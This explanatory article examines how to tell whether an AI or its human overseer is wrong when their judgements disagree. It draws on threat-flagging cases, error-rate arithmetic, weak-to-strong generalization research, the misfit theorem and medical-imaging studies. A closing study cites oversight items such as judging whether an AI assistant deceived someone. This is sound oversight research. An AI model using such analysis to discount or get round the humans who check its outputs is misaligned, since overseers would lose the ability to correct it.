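# When disagreement between an AI and its overseer shows that the AI is wrong

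## What can a disagreement between an AI and its overseer mean?

Human oversight of AI often works by comparing an AI's judgement of a case with someone else's. Software scans students' messages for threats, and a school official reads the ones it flags. A program removes an online comment, and a volunteer moderator decides whether it should have stayed up. The overseer is whoever judges the AI's output, usually a person or a panel but sometimes a second AI model. When the two disagree, the AI may be wrong, which is the natural reading, but it is also possible that the overseer made a mistake, that the case has no single right answer, or that the overseer holds a standard that colleagues don't share.

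### One flagged account, four explanations

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and staff then reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as The Decoder reported.

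This isn't a clear-cut disagreement, since the software raised a possible danger but, as far as the letter shows, did not recommend calling anyone. Still, if we take the flag to mean "this is a threat" and the review to mean "not one that the police need to hear about", each of the explanations is possible.

One possibility is that the AI was wrong. On the day of the review, the flag could easily have been a false alarm, since people write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company has people review flags because automated systems may pick up signs of concern but miss the intent behind them. Herold (2019) gives a much plainer example in *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*. A comic book artist in Texas tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats, and software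 used by the local school district flagged the tweet as a potential threat.

Human error is just as possible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how people label text, defines an annotation error as a label that someone assigned for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. People who review threats can make errors for the same reasons. The shooting alone does not show that the reviewers in the OpenAI case made one. They had to decide whether the messages met the threshold then in force, and a person can apply a threshold correctly and still clear somebody who later turns violent.

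The account may also have been an ambiguous case, where the evidence and the instructions allow more than one defensible answer. Applying "credible and imminent" takes a lot of judgment when a user names no target, means or date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible for exactly this situation, and that it would refer the account under the new criteria. The same messages would therefore lead to a referral now, though they did not under the old criteria.

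The remaining explanation is human variability. Overseers may judge the same case differently, and one overseer may judge it differently at different times, because of differing standards or inconsistency. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about a dozen employees debated the account. Some read the posts as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. If one of those employees had made the final decision, there would have been no disagreement with the flag.

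Ambiguity and variability are easy to confuse. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates them with invented examples. Two people judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always answers yes and the other always answers no, because each applies a consistent but different standard. With "Oh, that's just perfect", both people change their answers between sessions, because the remark could be sincere or sarcastic and nothing in it shows which. The categories can overlap. Someone who calls "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another is both inconsistent and, on one of those occasions, wrong.

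### The two-by-two table

Determining who was wrong requires an answer key, which is a record of the right answers that people trust enough to score both the AI and the overseer. Suppose there is an answer key for 200 messages, 20 of which are real threats. The prevalence, or share of cases that are truly positive, is then 10%. The AI and the overseer each read all 200 messages and either flag or clear each one.

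| Measure | Calculation | AI | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | real threats flagged, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 15 (75%) |
| Specificity | harmless messages cleared, out of 180 | 162 (90%) | 171 (95%) |
| Error rate | wrong answers, out of 200 | 22 (11%) | 14 (7%) |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that a judge clears. The error rate is the share of cases with a right answer that a judge gets wrong. It combines missed positives with false alarms, so it can hide how often a judge makes each kind of mistake. This overseer makes fewer mistakes overall than the AI but misses more of the threats.

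In real life nobody finds out what 200 writers intended, so people use a reference standard. This term from medical testing means the best available stand-in for an answer key, such as a biopsy or the verdict of an expert panel. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that opinion and practice in the field determine which method counts as "best available", and that a reference standard can be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients. When a new test can only be compared with a lesser method, the FDA asks companies to do the same arithmetic but report the results as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because the numbers no longer measure accuracy.

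Now suppose the AI and the overseer are both wrong about 6 of the 200 messages. They both miss two threats and both flag four harmless messages. Every message then falls into one of four cells.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 170 (they agree) | 8 (they disagree) |
| **AI wrong** | 16 (they disagree) | 6 (they agree) |

Without the answer key, an observer can't tell which cell a message belongs in, only that the two answers match on 176 messages and differ on 24. Each message has two possible answers and only one is right, so when the two judges differ, exactly one of them is wrong. A disagreement therefore places the message in one of the two mixed cells but doesn't show which one. Of the 17 messages that the AI flags and the overseer clears, 14 are harmless and 3 are real threats, but the observer can't tell them apart. How likely it is that the AI made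 the mistake depends on the prevalence of threats and on how often each judge errs. The FDA similarly warns that a disagreement between two medical tests does not show that the new test is wrong and the old one right, and that two tests can agree and both be wrong.

When there are more than two possible answers, a disagreement no longer guarantees that either the AI or its overseer is right. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, people sort claims into true, false and unverifiable, and the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is false. If an AI answers "true" and its overseer answers "unverifiable", they disagree and both are wrong, so the bottom-right cell no longer guarantees agreement. Many questions in content moderation also have more than two possible answers. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), one AI model labels a post as intolerance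 because it targets Christian sentiments, while another labels the same post as rude because of its crude language. A moderator might accept either label, or think that neither fits.

If a moderator could reasonably accept either answer, the post doesn't belong in the table, because an answer can be called right or wrong only when there is a right answer.

### Scoring the AI against human labels

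The usual way to measure an AI's accuracy doesn't account for these complications. Political scientists have long compared automated labels with hand-coded ones and treated each disagreement as an error by the algorithm (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026). Similarly, researchers who test AI models as judges of other models' output collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into a single "gold label", and report how often the AI matches it (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025).

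Scoring this way treats the overseer's answers as correct by definition. The right-hand column of the table is then empty, and every disagreement counts as "AI wrong, overseer right", whatever caused it.

In the example, the AI's apparent error rate becomes 24 out of 200, or 12%. The true rate is 11%. The two figures are close only by luck, because the 12% includes eight messages on which the AI was right and leaves out six on which the AI and the overseer were both wrong.

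If we add 20 ambiguous messages and the AI and the overseer disagree on nine of them, the apparent error rate rises to 33 out of 220, or 15%, although neither has made another mistake. A colleague of the overseer might give the same answers on the original 200 messages but read the ambiguous ones a little differently, and disagree with the AI on only three. Measured against the colleague's answers, the same AI has an apparent error rate of about 12%.

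Guerdan and colleagues describe another source of disagreement, unrelated to the AI's ability. Two raters may both think that "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic. If the form makes them choose one, they may choose differently even though they hold the same view. Merging the ratings doesn't solve this. A majority vote can cancel out one person's lapse of attention, but according to *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), it can also hide that annotators had legitimate reasons to differ.

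Nakamura and colleagues think it was reasonable to count a mismatch with human labels as the AI's error when automated methods were crude and people could safely assume that a human reading came closer to a text's meaning. Guerdan and colleagues accept the practice where each item has one correct rating. Both groups object that comparing an AI with human labels shows only whether the AI reproduces those labels. Nakamura and colleagues stress that the comparison cannot show whether the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the text has several defensible readings.

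The same habit turns up outside research. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on a district in Lawrence, Kansas, where monitoring software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and school officials dismissed many of them as nonissues. Calling the dismissed alerts false alarms assumes that the officials were right. For one group of alerts, there was better evidence than the officials' judgment. The software had flagged photography students' pictures as nudity, and students who had kept copies could show that it was mistaken.

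### Where there is no answer key

Some questions have answers that anyone can check. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an AI system that watches school cameras for guns. Police in Maryland allegedly detained four teenagers at gunpoint over an object that turned out to be a bag of Doritos, even though the alert had already been cancelled. Whatever a court makes of the response, a search could settle whether the object was a gun.

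The flagged ChatGPT account is a harder case. A user's intent is a fact, but reviewers cannot look it up. Later violence may reveal it, but the absence of violence reveals very little, so most decisions to clear an account are never checked. In several other fields where people now oversee AI, even this late and partial evidence is missing.

Content moderation is the clearest case. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, give an example from Reddit in which a bot removes a comment because of a word filter, a moderator restores it, and a second moderator removes it again. The researchers treated the last action as the correct answer for scoring because that decision stood, but another moderator might have reversed it. Large platforms try to reduce such differences by writing near-mechanical policies that leave frontline reviewers little discretion, a practice that *CoPE*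 (2025) describes. Reviewers who follow the same policy closely should agree more often, but they will also share any errors it contains.

Safety ratings of AI output have the same gap. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate how safe other models' responses are, two annotators independently labelled responses using the same hazard categories. They differed on 29 responses, and one designated annotator's label was used for all of them. That rule is a workable way to finish a dataset, but it gives no reason to think that the designated annotator was right all 29 times.

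Judging research proposals may be the hardest of all, because the research has not been done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It treats as correct the preference of one experienced researcher who still felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares machine-written proposals with the papers that a research community went on to publish. Those papers record what people chose to work on, which need not be what was most worth doing.

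Disease leaves traces in tissue that could be used to check a diagnosis, but doctors do not take tissue from every patient, least of all from those who seem healthy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examines this problem for a disease around the roots of teeth. The labels for training and testing AI systems often come from a clinician who read the same X-ray that the AI reads. If the X-ray does not show the disease, both will probably miss it. The "accuracy" reported in a study that uses such labels measures how often the AI agrees with the clinician.

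In all these fields, an overseer cannot directly count the AI's errors or their own. Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from patterns of agreement using latent class models, but only by making assumptions about how the judges err. Anyone can see whether two answers match, so people use disagreement to decide what to check. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of hate speech moderation, uses the items that human annotators disagree on most as a proxy for those that deserve human review first, though it notes that these items are not necessarily ambiguous. A team that has time to recheck 24 of the 200 messages should probably start with the 24 disputed ones, because each contains exactly one mistake. But the other 176 include six messages that both judges got wrong, and the team cannot tell these from the 170 that both got right.

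## Which of the two is more likely to be wrong?

In the example, the AI was wrong on 16 of the 24 disputed messages and the overseer on the other eight. Counting these errors required an answer key, but the same two-to-one odds can be calculated from three overall figures: how often the AI is wrong, how often the overseer is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same message. Anyone who can estimate those figures, even roughly, can work out who is more likely to be wrong in a new dispute.

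### The odds in a single disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers, only one of which is right. Let a be the AI's error rate, h the (human) overseer's error rate, and c the share of all cases that both get wrong. The AI's errors include the ones it shares with the overseer, so the AI alone is wrong on a − c of the cases, and the overseer alone is wrong on h − c. These are the only cases on which they disagree, so disagreements make up a + h − 2c of all cases, and

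P(AI wrong, given a disagreement) = (a − c) / (a + h − 2c).

For the 200 messages, a is 0.11, h is 0.07 and c is 0.03, which gives 0.08 / 0.12, or two thirds.

The result is more than one half when a − c is greater than h − c. The shared errors, c, cancel out, so this happens exactly when a is greater than h. Whichever of the two makes more mistakes overall is therefore more likely to be wrong when they disagree, whether or not they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

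The value of c does change how lopsided the odds are. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of cases and the overseer on 20%. If their errors are independent, so that the AI is equally likely to err whether or not the overseer does, then c is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. If the two find the same cases hard, c is larger.

| Share that both get wrong (c) | Share on which they disagree | AI wrong, given a disagreement | AI wrong, given agreement |
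|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independent errors) | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.10 (the overseer shares every AI error) | 10% | 0% | 11% |

As the overlap grows, more of the AI's mistakes occur in cases where the overseer agrees with it. In the bottom row, the AI is wrong as often as in the top row, but an overseer who reviewed only the disagreements would find none of its errors.

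In the first two rows, the AI is probably right in any given dispute, but a disagreement still raises the chance that it is wrong, from 10% before the answers are compared to 31% or 25%. With independent errors, a disagreement raises this chance whenever the overseer is right more than half the time. So it can make sense to recheck the disputed cases first while expecting most of the rechecks to favour the AI.

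With more than two possible answers, the AI remains more likely to be wrong than the overseer exactly when a is greater than h. But both can now be wrong in the same dispute, so an AI that makes fewer mistakes than its overseer could still be wrong in most of their disputes, if the overseer is usually wrong in them too.

### Who raised the flag

The formula treats all disagreements alike. In practice, people also know which answer the AI gave and which the overseer gave, and this can matter much more than the overall error rates.

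Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of threats) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of harmless messages), while the overseer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among threats, and among harmless messages, a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other. Both read the same 100,000 messages, of which 1% are threats. The AI flags 900 of the 1,000 threats, and the overseer clears 30% of those, or 270. The AI also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless messages, and the overseer clears 95% of those, or 9,405. So of the 9,675 messages that only the AI flags, 97% are harmless.

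| | 1% are threats | 50% are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI flags | 9,405 harmless, 270 threats | 4,750 harmless, 13,500 threats |
| AI wrong | 97% | 26% |
| Only the overseer flags | 4,455 harmless, 70 threats | 2,250 harmless, 3,500 threats |
| AI wrong | 1.5% | 61% |

Each judge's skill is the same in both columns, so the change in prevalence alone reverses both answers. When threats are rare, there are so many harmless messages that even a small false alarm rate produces more false flags than there are real threats, so the only judge to flag a message is probably wrong. When threats are common, the only judge to clear a message is probably wrong. With these figures, a flag raised only by the AI is more likely right than wrong once prevalence passes 26%, and a flag raised only by the overseer once it passes 39%.

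The overall error rates alone don't show this difference. At 1% prevalence, the AI errs on 10% of messages and the overseer on about 5%, so the formula gives a 67% chance that the AI is wrong in a dispute. That figure is correct as an average over all disputes, but the actual chance in each kind of dispute is different.

Many things that people ask AI to watch for are rare, including school shootings and most serious diseases. An overseer who dismisses nearly all of the cases that only the AI flagged may therefore be right nearly every time, but that does not show that the AI is the worse detector. In the example, 98.5% of the cases that only the overseer flagged are false alarms too. The school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, who dismissed many of their software's alerts, might have raised a similar share of false alarms if they had read every message themselves.

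Although 97% of the AI's lone flags are wrong, ignoring them would also be a mistake, because they include 270 of the 300 threats the overseer misses. Finding those 270 means rechecking about 36 messages for each one, which is a lot of work to catch rude comments but perhaps not to catch planned shootings.

The error rates also have to be for the kind of case in dispute. The AI that errs on 10% of messages overall might err on 30% of sarcastic messages and 5% of the rest, while the overseer, who errs on 20% overall, errs on 10% of sarcastic messages and 22.5% of the rest. If a fifth of the messages are sarcastic and errors are independent within each group, the AI is wrong in 79% of disputes over sarcastic messages and 15% of the others. Someone who knew only the overall rates would side with the AI every time and would usually be wrong when the message was sarcastic. Accuracy figures from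 a test set that is half threats and half harmless messages can mislead in the same way, because they reflect the prevalence in the right-hand column, and threats are much rarer than that at most schools.

### When the AI is more capable than its overseer

As an AI improves, the overseer becomes more likely to be the one who is wrong when they disagree. If the AI errs on 2% of cases and the overseer on 20%, and their errors are independent, the AI is wrong in fewer than 8% of their disagreements, so an overseer who counted every disagreement as an AI error would usually be mistaken.

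But independence is hard to defend when an AI has learned its task from the overseer's labels, because it may have learned the overseer's mistakes too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small AI model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, which made it a decent but imperfect supervisor, and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. To see how well the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

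The student nearly always became more accurate than its supervisor, even though it could have learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically closed about half of the gap between the supervisor and a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to real oversight.

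Burns and colleagues had an answer key, so they could measure how often the student agreed with the supervisor when the supervisor was right and when it was wrong. Larger students copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, which surprised the researchers, since a larger model has more capacity to copy. Overall agreement was still high, and often higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. When that happens on a two-answer task, more than half of the student's mistakes are ones the supervisor made too. Agreement is 1 − (a + h − 2c), where a is the student's error rate, h is the supervisor's, and c is the rate at which both are wrong. The supervisor's accuracy is 1 − h, so agreement is higher only if c is more than half of a.

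The researchers then also rewarded the student during training for keeping to its own confident predictions when they contradicted the labels. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly on cases the supervisor had got wrong. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the typical share of the gap the student closed rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which by similar arithmetic means the student shared fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

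How far a student improves on its supervisor, and so how much weight their disagreements deserve, depends on how easy the supervisor's errors are to imitate. Two side experiments support this general point, though the models are now several generations old. In one, the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, then flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student could not predict the random errors, and it became much more accurate than its labels. In the other, they made copying trivial by including the supervisor's answer in every question. The student then closed almost none of the gap (0.2%, against about 20% before), and the change in training that had worked so well barely helped. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at imitating people.

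### The misfit theorem

Burns and colleagues also saw that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score. They measure error as the average squared difference from the right answer. The average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's is the misfit. Their theorem is

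student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree. The theorem needs three assumptions. Training must find the function that best matches the supervisor's labels, out of all those the student can learn, across all cases and not only a sample. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, which means that it includes every weighted average of any two functions in it. The right answers must also be realisable, which means that the set includes the function that gives them.

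Suppose that two essays both deserve a 3. The supervisor likes neat handwriting and gives the neat one a 5 and the other a 3. The student reads typed copies and sees no difference in quality, so it has to give both essays the same score. The closest it can come to the supervisor's labels is to give both a 4. The supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 0) / 2, or 2. The student's is (1 + 1) / 2, or 1, and the misfit between the student's scores and the supervisor's labels is also 1. The student's error therefore equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It is half the supervisor's error because the student couldn't reproduce the preference for neat handwriting.

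The general proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The supervisor's answers are at W and the right answers are at T. Everything the student can learn forms a convex region that contains T, and training takes the student to S, the point in that region closest to W. If the angle at S between the lines to W and T were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S towards T would bring the student closer to W. That step would stay inside the region because the region is convex, so S would not be the closest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from S to T (the student's error) plus the squared distance from S to W (the misfit) is then at most the squared distance from W to T (the supervisor's error).

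Measuring misfit doesn't require an answer key, because it compares the AI's answers with the overseer's, and both are available. An error can't be negative, so if the assumptions hold, the overseer's error must be at least as large as the misfit.

But the assumptions are about the right answers, which nobody has. If the neat essay in the earlier example really is better and deserves its 5, the supervisor is right about both essays. The student still gives each a 4, and the misfit is still 1, but all of it is now the student's error. The labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the realisability assumption holds.

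Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. When the student had the better internal representation of the data, its gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the two models, the misfit matched the accuracy the student had lost. A larger student can also be the weaker model without a swap. When both models had very little data to learn their representations from, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and its disagreements with the smaller one measured its own errors.

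A second theorem in the paper covers students that can only approximate the right answers and are trained on a limited sample of labels. The inequality still holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student becomes able to match the right answers more closely and as the sample grows. These terms are not always small. In a test on predicting how well molecules dissolve, one supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

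Most oversight involves categories such as "threat" and "harmless", not scores. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to categories by showing that the geometric argument works for Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and is closely related to the usual training objective for classifiers.

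Their version has some drawbacks. The student has to minimise the divergence in the opposite direction from normal training. Standard classifiers don't form a convex set, so the researchers train a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The guarantee covers the quality of the predicted probabilities, not the number of right answers. A student whose confidence in a wrong answer drops from 99% to 60% has improved by this measure, even though it still gives the wrong answer.

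In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on real text and images, larger students had more misfit and lower error, as the theory predicts. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, so part of each student's disagreement with its supervisor was not a correction. They attributed much of this gap to a lack of realisability, because even students trained on correct labels made errors. When they scored both models against the best student's answers instead of the true ones, misfit and improvement matched more closely.

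Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, went further and dropped both convexity and realisability. Their inequality holds on average over repeated training runs, and it has a leftover term for which they give an explicit formula:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + leftover.

The leftover is zero when the student's answers match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. This makes the result much more general, but it doesn't help with the essay example. If the neat essay deserves its 5 and the supervisor always scores the pair correctly, the leftover is 2. By the inequality, the student's error is then at most 0 − 1 + 2, or 1, which is true but gives no reason to trust the student. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people generally can't compute that average supervisor in practice,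 so they usually can't tell how large the leftover is.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) sums up the original theorem as "the larger the misfit, the larger the improvement". An overseer can safely rely on this only if there are independent grounds for thinking that the student could represent the right answers. The theorem also covers only the disagreement that remains after a student has been trained to match its own supervisor as closely as it can. It doesn't apply to a moderator's dispute with an AI that learned from other people's labels, and it concerns average error, so it can't show which of the two is right in any single case.

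The reason the student failed to match its labels also matters. In the essay example, it could not see the handwriting. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead considers a student with exactly the same capacity as its teacher, and attributes the failure to having too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show for a simple type of network that a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in practice. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Disagreements with the same overseer may therefore deserve different weight depending on when in training the student gave its answers.

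### Tests on newer models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with newer open models. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion and tested them on 15 two-answer tasks. Before the students trained on the supervisors' labels, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, while the supervisors, which had already trained on correct labels, were right 79.2% of the time. A disagreement at that point was more likely to be the student's mistake, even though the student was the larger model. After the students trained on those labels, their average rose to 82.5%, so a disagreement was then more likely to be the supervisor's mistake.

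Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the students on correct labels and used them to sort the test questions. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, the student correctly contradicted its supervisor 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was right only 42.2% of the time and wrongly contradicted its supervisor the other 57.8%.

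The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the student was wrong when it disagreed with its supervisor. Either the supervisor or the copy was right on about 89% of questions, so the supervisor was wrong and the copy right on about 10%, and both were wrong on about 11%. The student got 72% of the first group and about 10% of the second right, so it correctly contradicted its supervisor on about 8% of all questions. It was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor overall, so it must also have wrongly contradicted it on about 5%. The student was therefore wrong in nearly four out of ten disagreements. It was more likely to be right than its supervisor, but not nearly often enough to justify deferring to it every time.

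Students gained most on tasks where their initial mistakes overlapped least with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a similar relationship mathematically. Goel and colleagues left three other supervisors out of their analysis. These were less accurate than the untrained student on some tasks, and learning from them made the student worse.

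A much wider gap makes the odds clearer. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. The supervisor was right 52.6% of the time, and the student reached 86.0% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels. Even if all of the student's mistakes were on questions the supervisor got right, the student would be right more than three times as often as the supervisor when they disagreed.

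To work out which of the supervisor's labels to believe, they then trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was right, and kept only the labels that scored highest. The student reached 87.1%, about the same as with correct labels (87.0%). Keeping only the labels on which two weak supervisors agreed gave 85.1%, slightly worse than random selection. But the small network had to learn from questions with known answers. These could come from a different dataset, but the method worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so someone still needs an answer key for a fairly similar task.

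Results are more mixed for human preferences, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers at Anthropic spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and closed 23% of the gap between supervisor and student. A team of AI agents working on the same problem closed 97%. One of the agents' best methods, which closed 93%, compared the supervisor's labels with a signal extracted from the student without labels. Where the two conflicted, the method gave the example almost no weight in training, without determining which was right.

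Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike the previous method, this one decided which side to trust by estimating how likely each of the supervisor's labels was to be wrong. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. The researchers think that the preferences they extracted from the larger model were too weak to correct the labels, and that they may not have found the right way to extract them.

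## Who turned out to be wrong when disagreements were checked?

The odds in the last section depend on error rates that an overseer usually has to guess. In a few studies, researchers checked disagreements against something more reliable than either side's opinion, such as a biopsy, a specialist panel or a benchmark's answers. In some of these studies the AI was right in most of the disagreements, and in one it was right in almost none.

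### Three studies of medical scans

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues had 17 radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women, first without an AI's risk scores and then, after a month's break, with them. Half of the women had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The others had a benign biopsy or no cancer diagnosis in the following two years.

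When the AI disagreed with consultants, the most experienced group, it was right in 174 of 319 readings (55%). It was right in 238 of 380 disagreements with senior residents (63%) and 560 of 838 with junior residents (67%). The paper doesn't state which round these readings came from, but the numbers fit only the round with AI help, so these disagreements remained after the radiologists had seen the AI's score. In that round, consultants were right in 84% of their readings, senior residents in 80% and junior residents in 79%. Combining these figures with the disagreements gives the AI an accuracy of about 85% for each group, and it should be the same for all three. Using the radiologists' accuracy from the unaided round instead would give values ranging from 81% to 84%.

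Whichever side suspected cancer was usually right. When only the AI did, it was right in 157 of 236 disputes with consultants, and when only the consultant did, the consultant was right in 66 of 83. That would change if cancer were as rare as it is in screening. If only 1% of the women had cancer, and the AI and the consultants kept the same sensitivity and specificity and overlapped in the same way, the consultants would be right in about 81% of disputes. The AI was right in 55% of the disputes here, but that figure is a poor guide to who would be right in a screening clinic.

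Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran an AI on 3,316 scans from ordinary hospital work. Radiologists in Utrecht had already checked the scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The AI and the original report differed on 95 scans. Two doctors reviewed these independently, and a third settled the cases on which they disagreed. They found 69 errors in the radiologists' reports, 60 of them missed clots, and 25 errors by the AI. (The published errors add up to 94, one fewer than the number of disputed scans.) The AI was right in about 73% of the disagreements, although the reviewers could see which answer had come from the AI.

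*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with seven radiologists who looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. Two other consultants, who also had the children's medical details and earlier X-rays, decided the correct answers. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them (88%).

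One reason is that the cases were unfamiliar to the AI. Its developers had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays, but not specifically on bones that have repeatedly broken and healed. In an earlier study of 478 children, its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 85%. In the children with brittle bones, these fell to 86% and 57% for whole examinations. The AI missed 80 of the 206 individual fractures, while the average radiologist missed 41. The overseers were also unusually skilled, since all seven radiologists had a special interest in children's X-rays.

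The size of the panel probably mattered at least as much. The average radiologist correctly judged whether an image showed a fracture 84.6% of the time and the AI 82.1%, so disputes with a single radiologist would have been much closer to even. A large majority is far less likely to be wrong than one person. If seven people each erred independently on 20% of cases, five or more would be wrong together on only about 0.5% of cases. Radiologists tend to find the same images hard, so their majorities are less reliable than that. Still, when five or six of the seven contradicted the AI, they were right 50 times out of 60, and when all seven did, they were right all 26 times.

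However, the reference standard may have made the panel look more accurate than it was. The two consultants who set it were also radiologists reading X-rays, so if specialists tend to mistake some feature of these bones for a fracture, the panel and the reference could both be wrong, and the AI's correct answer would be counted as an error. This is much less of a concern in the mammography study because it used biopsies.

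### Harder questions and ordinary people

The people who check AI output are often not specialists. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 raters online for tasks closer to AI oversight, such as deciding whether an AI assistant had deceived someone or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets with known answers. Three raters answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

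These committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on 22%. So when only one side was right, it was the humans 45% of the time, or 48% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet. Someone who could always tell which side was right would score 78% by choosing between the humans and Sonnet, far better than either alone.

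The humans' mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. As a result, the humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

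Who was right depended heavily on the subject. One test had 58 questions, drawn from laws and medical sources, about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. The committees answered 38% correctly and Sonnet 84%, and Sonnet was right in nearly nine out of ten disputes. On the household robot tasks, the humans were more accurate (85% against 78%) and were right in about three quarters of disputes.

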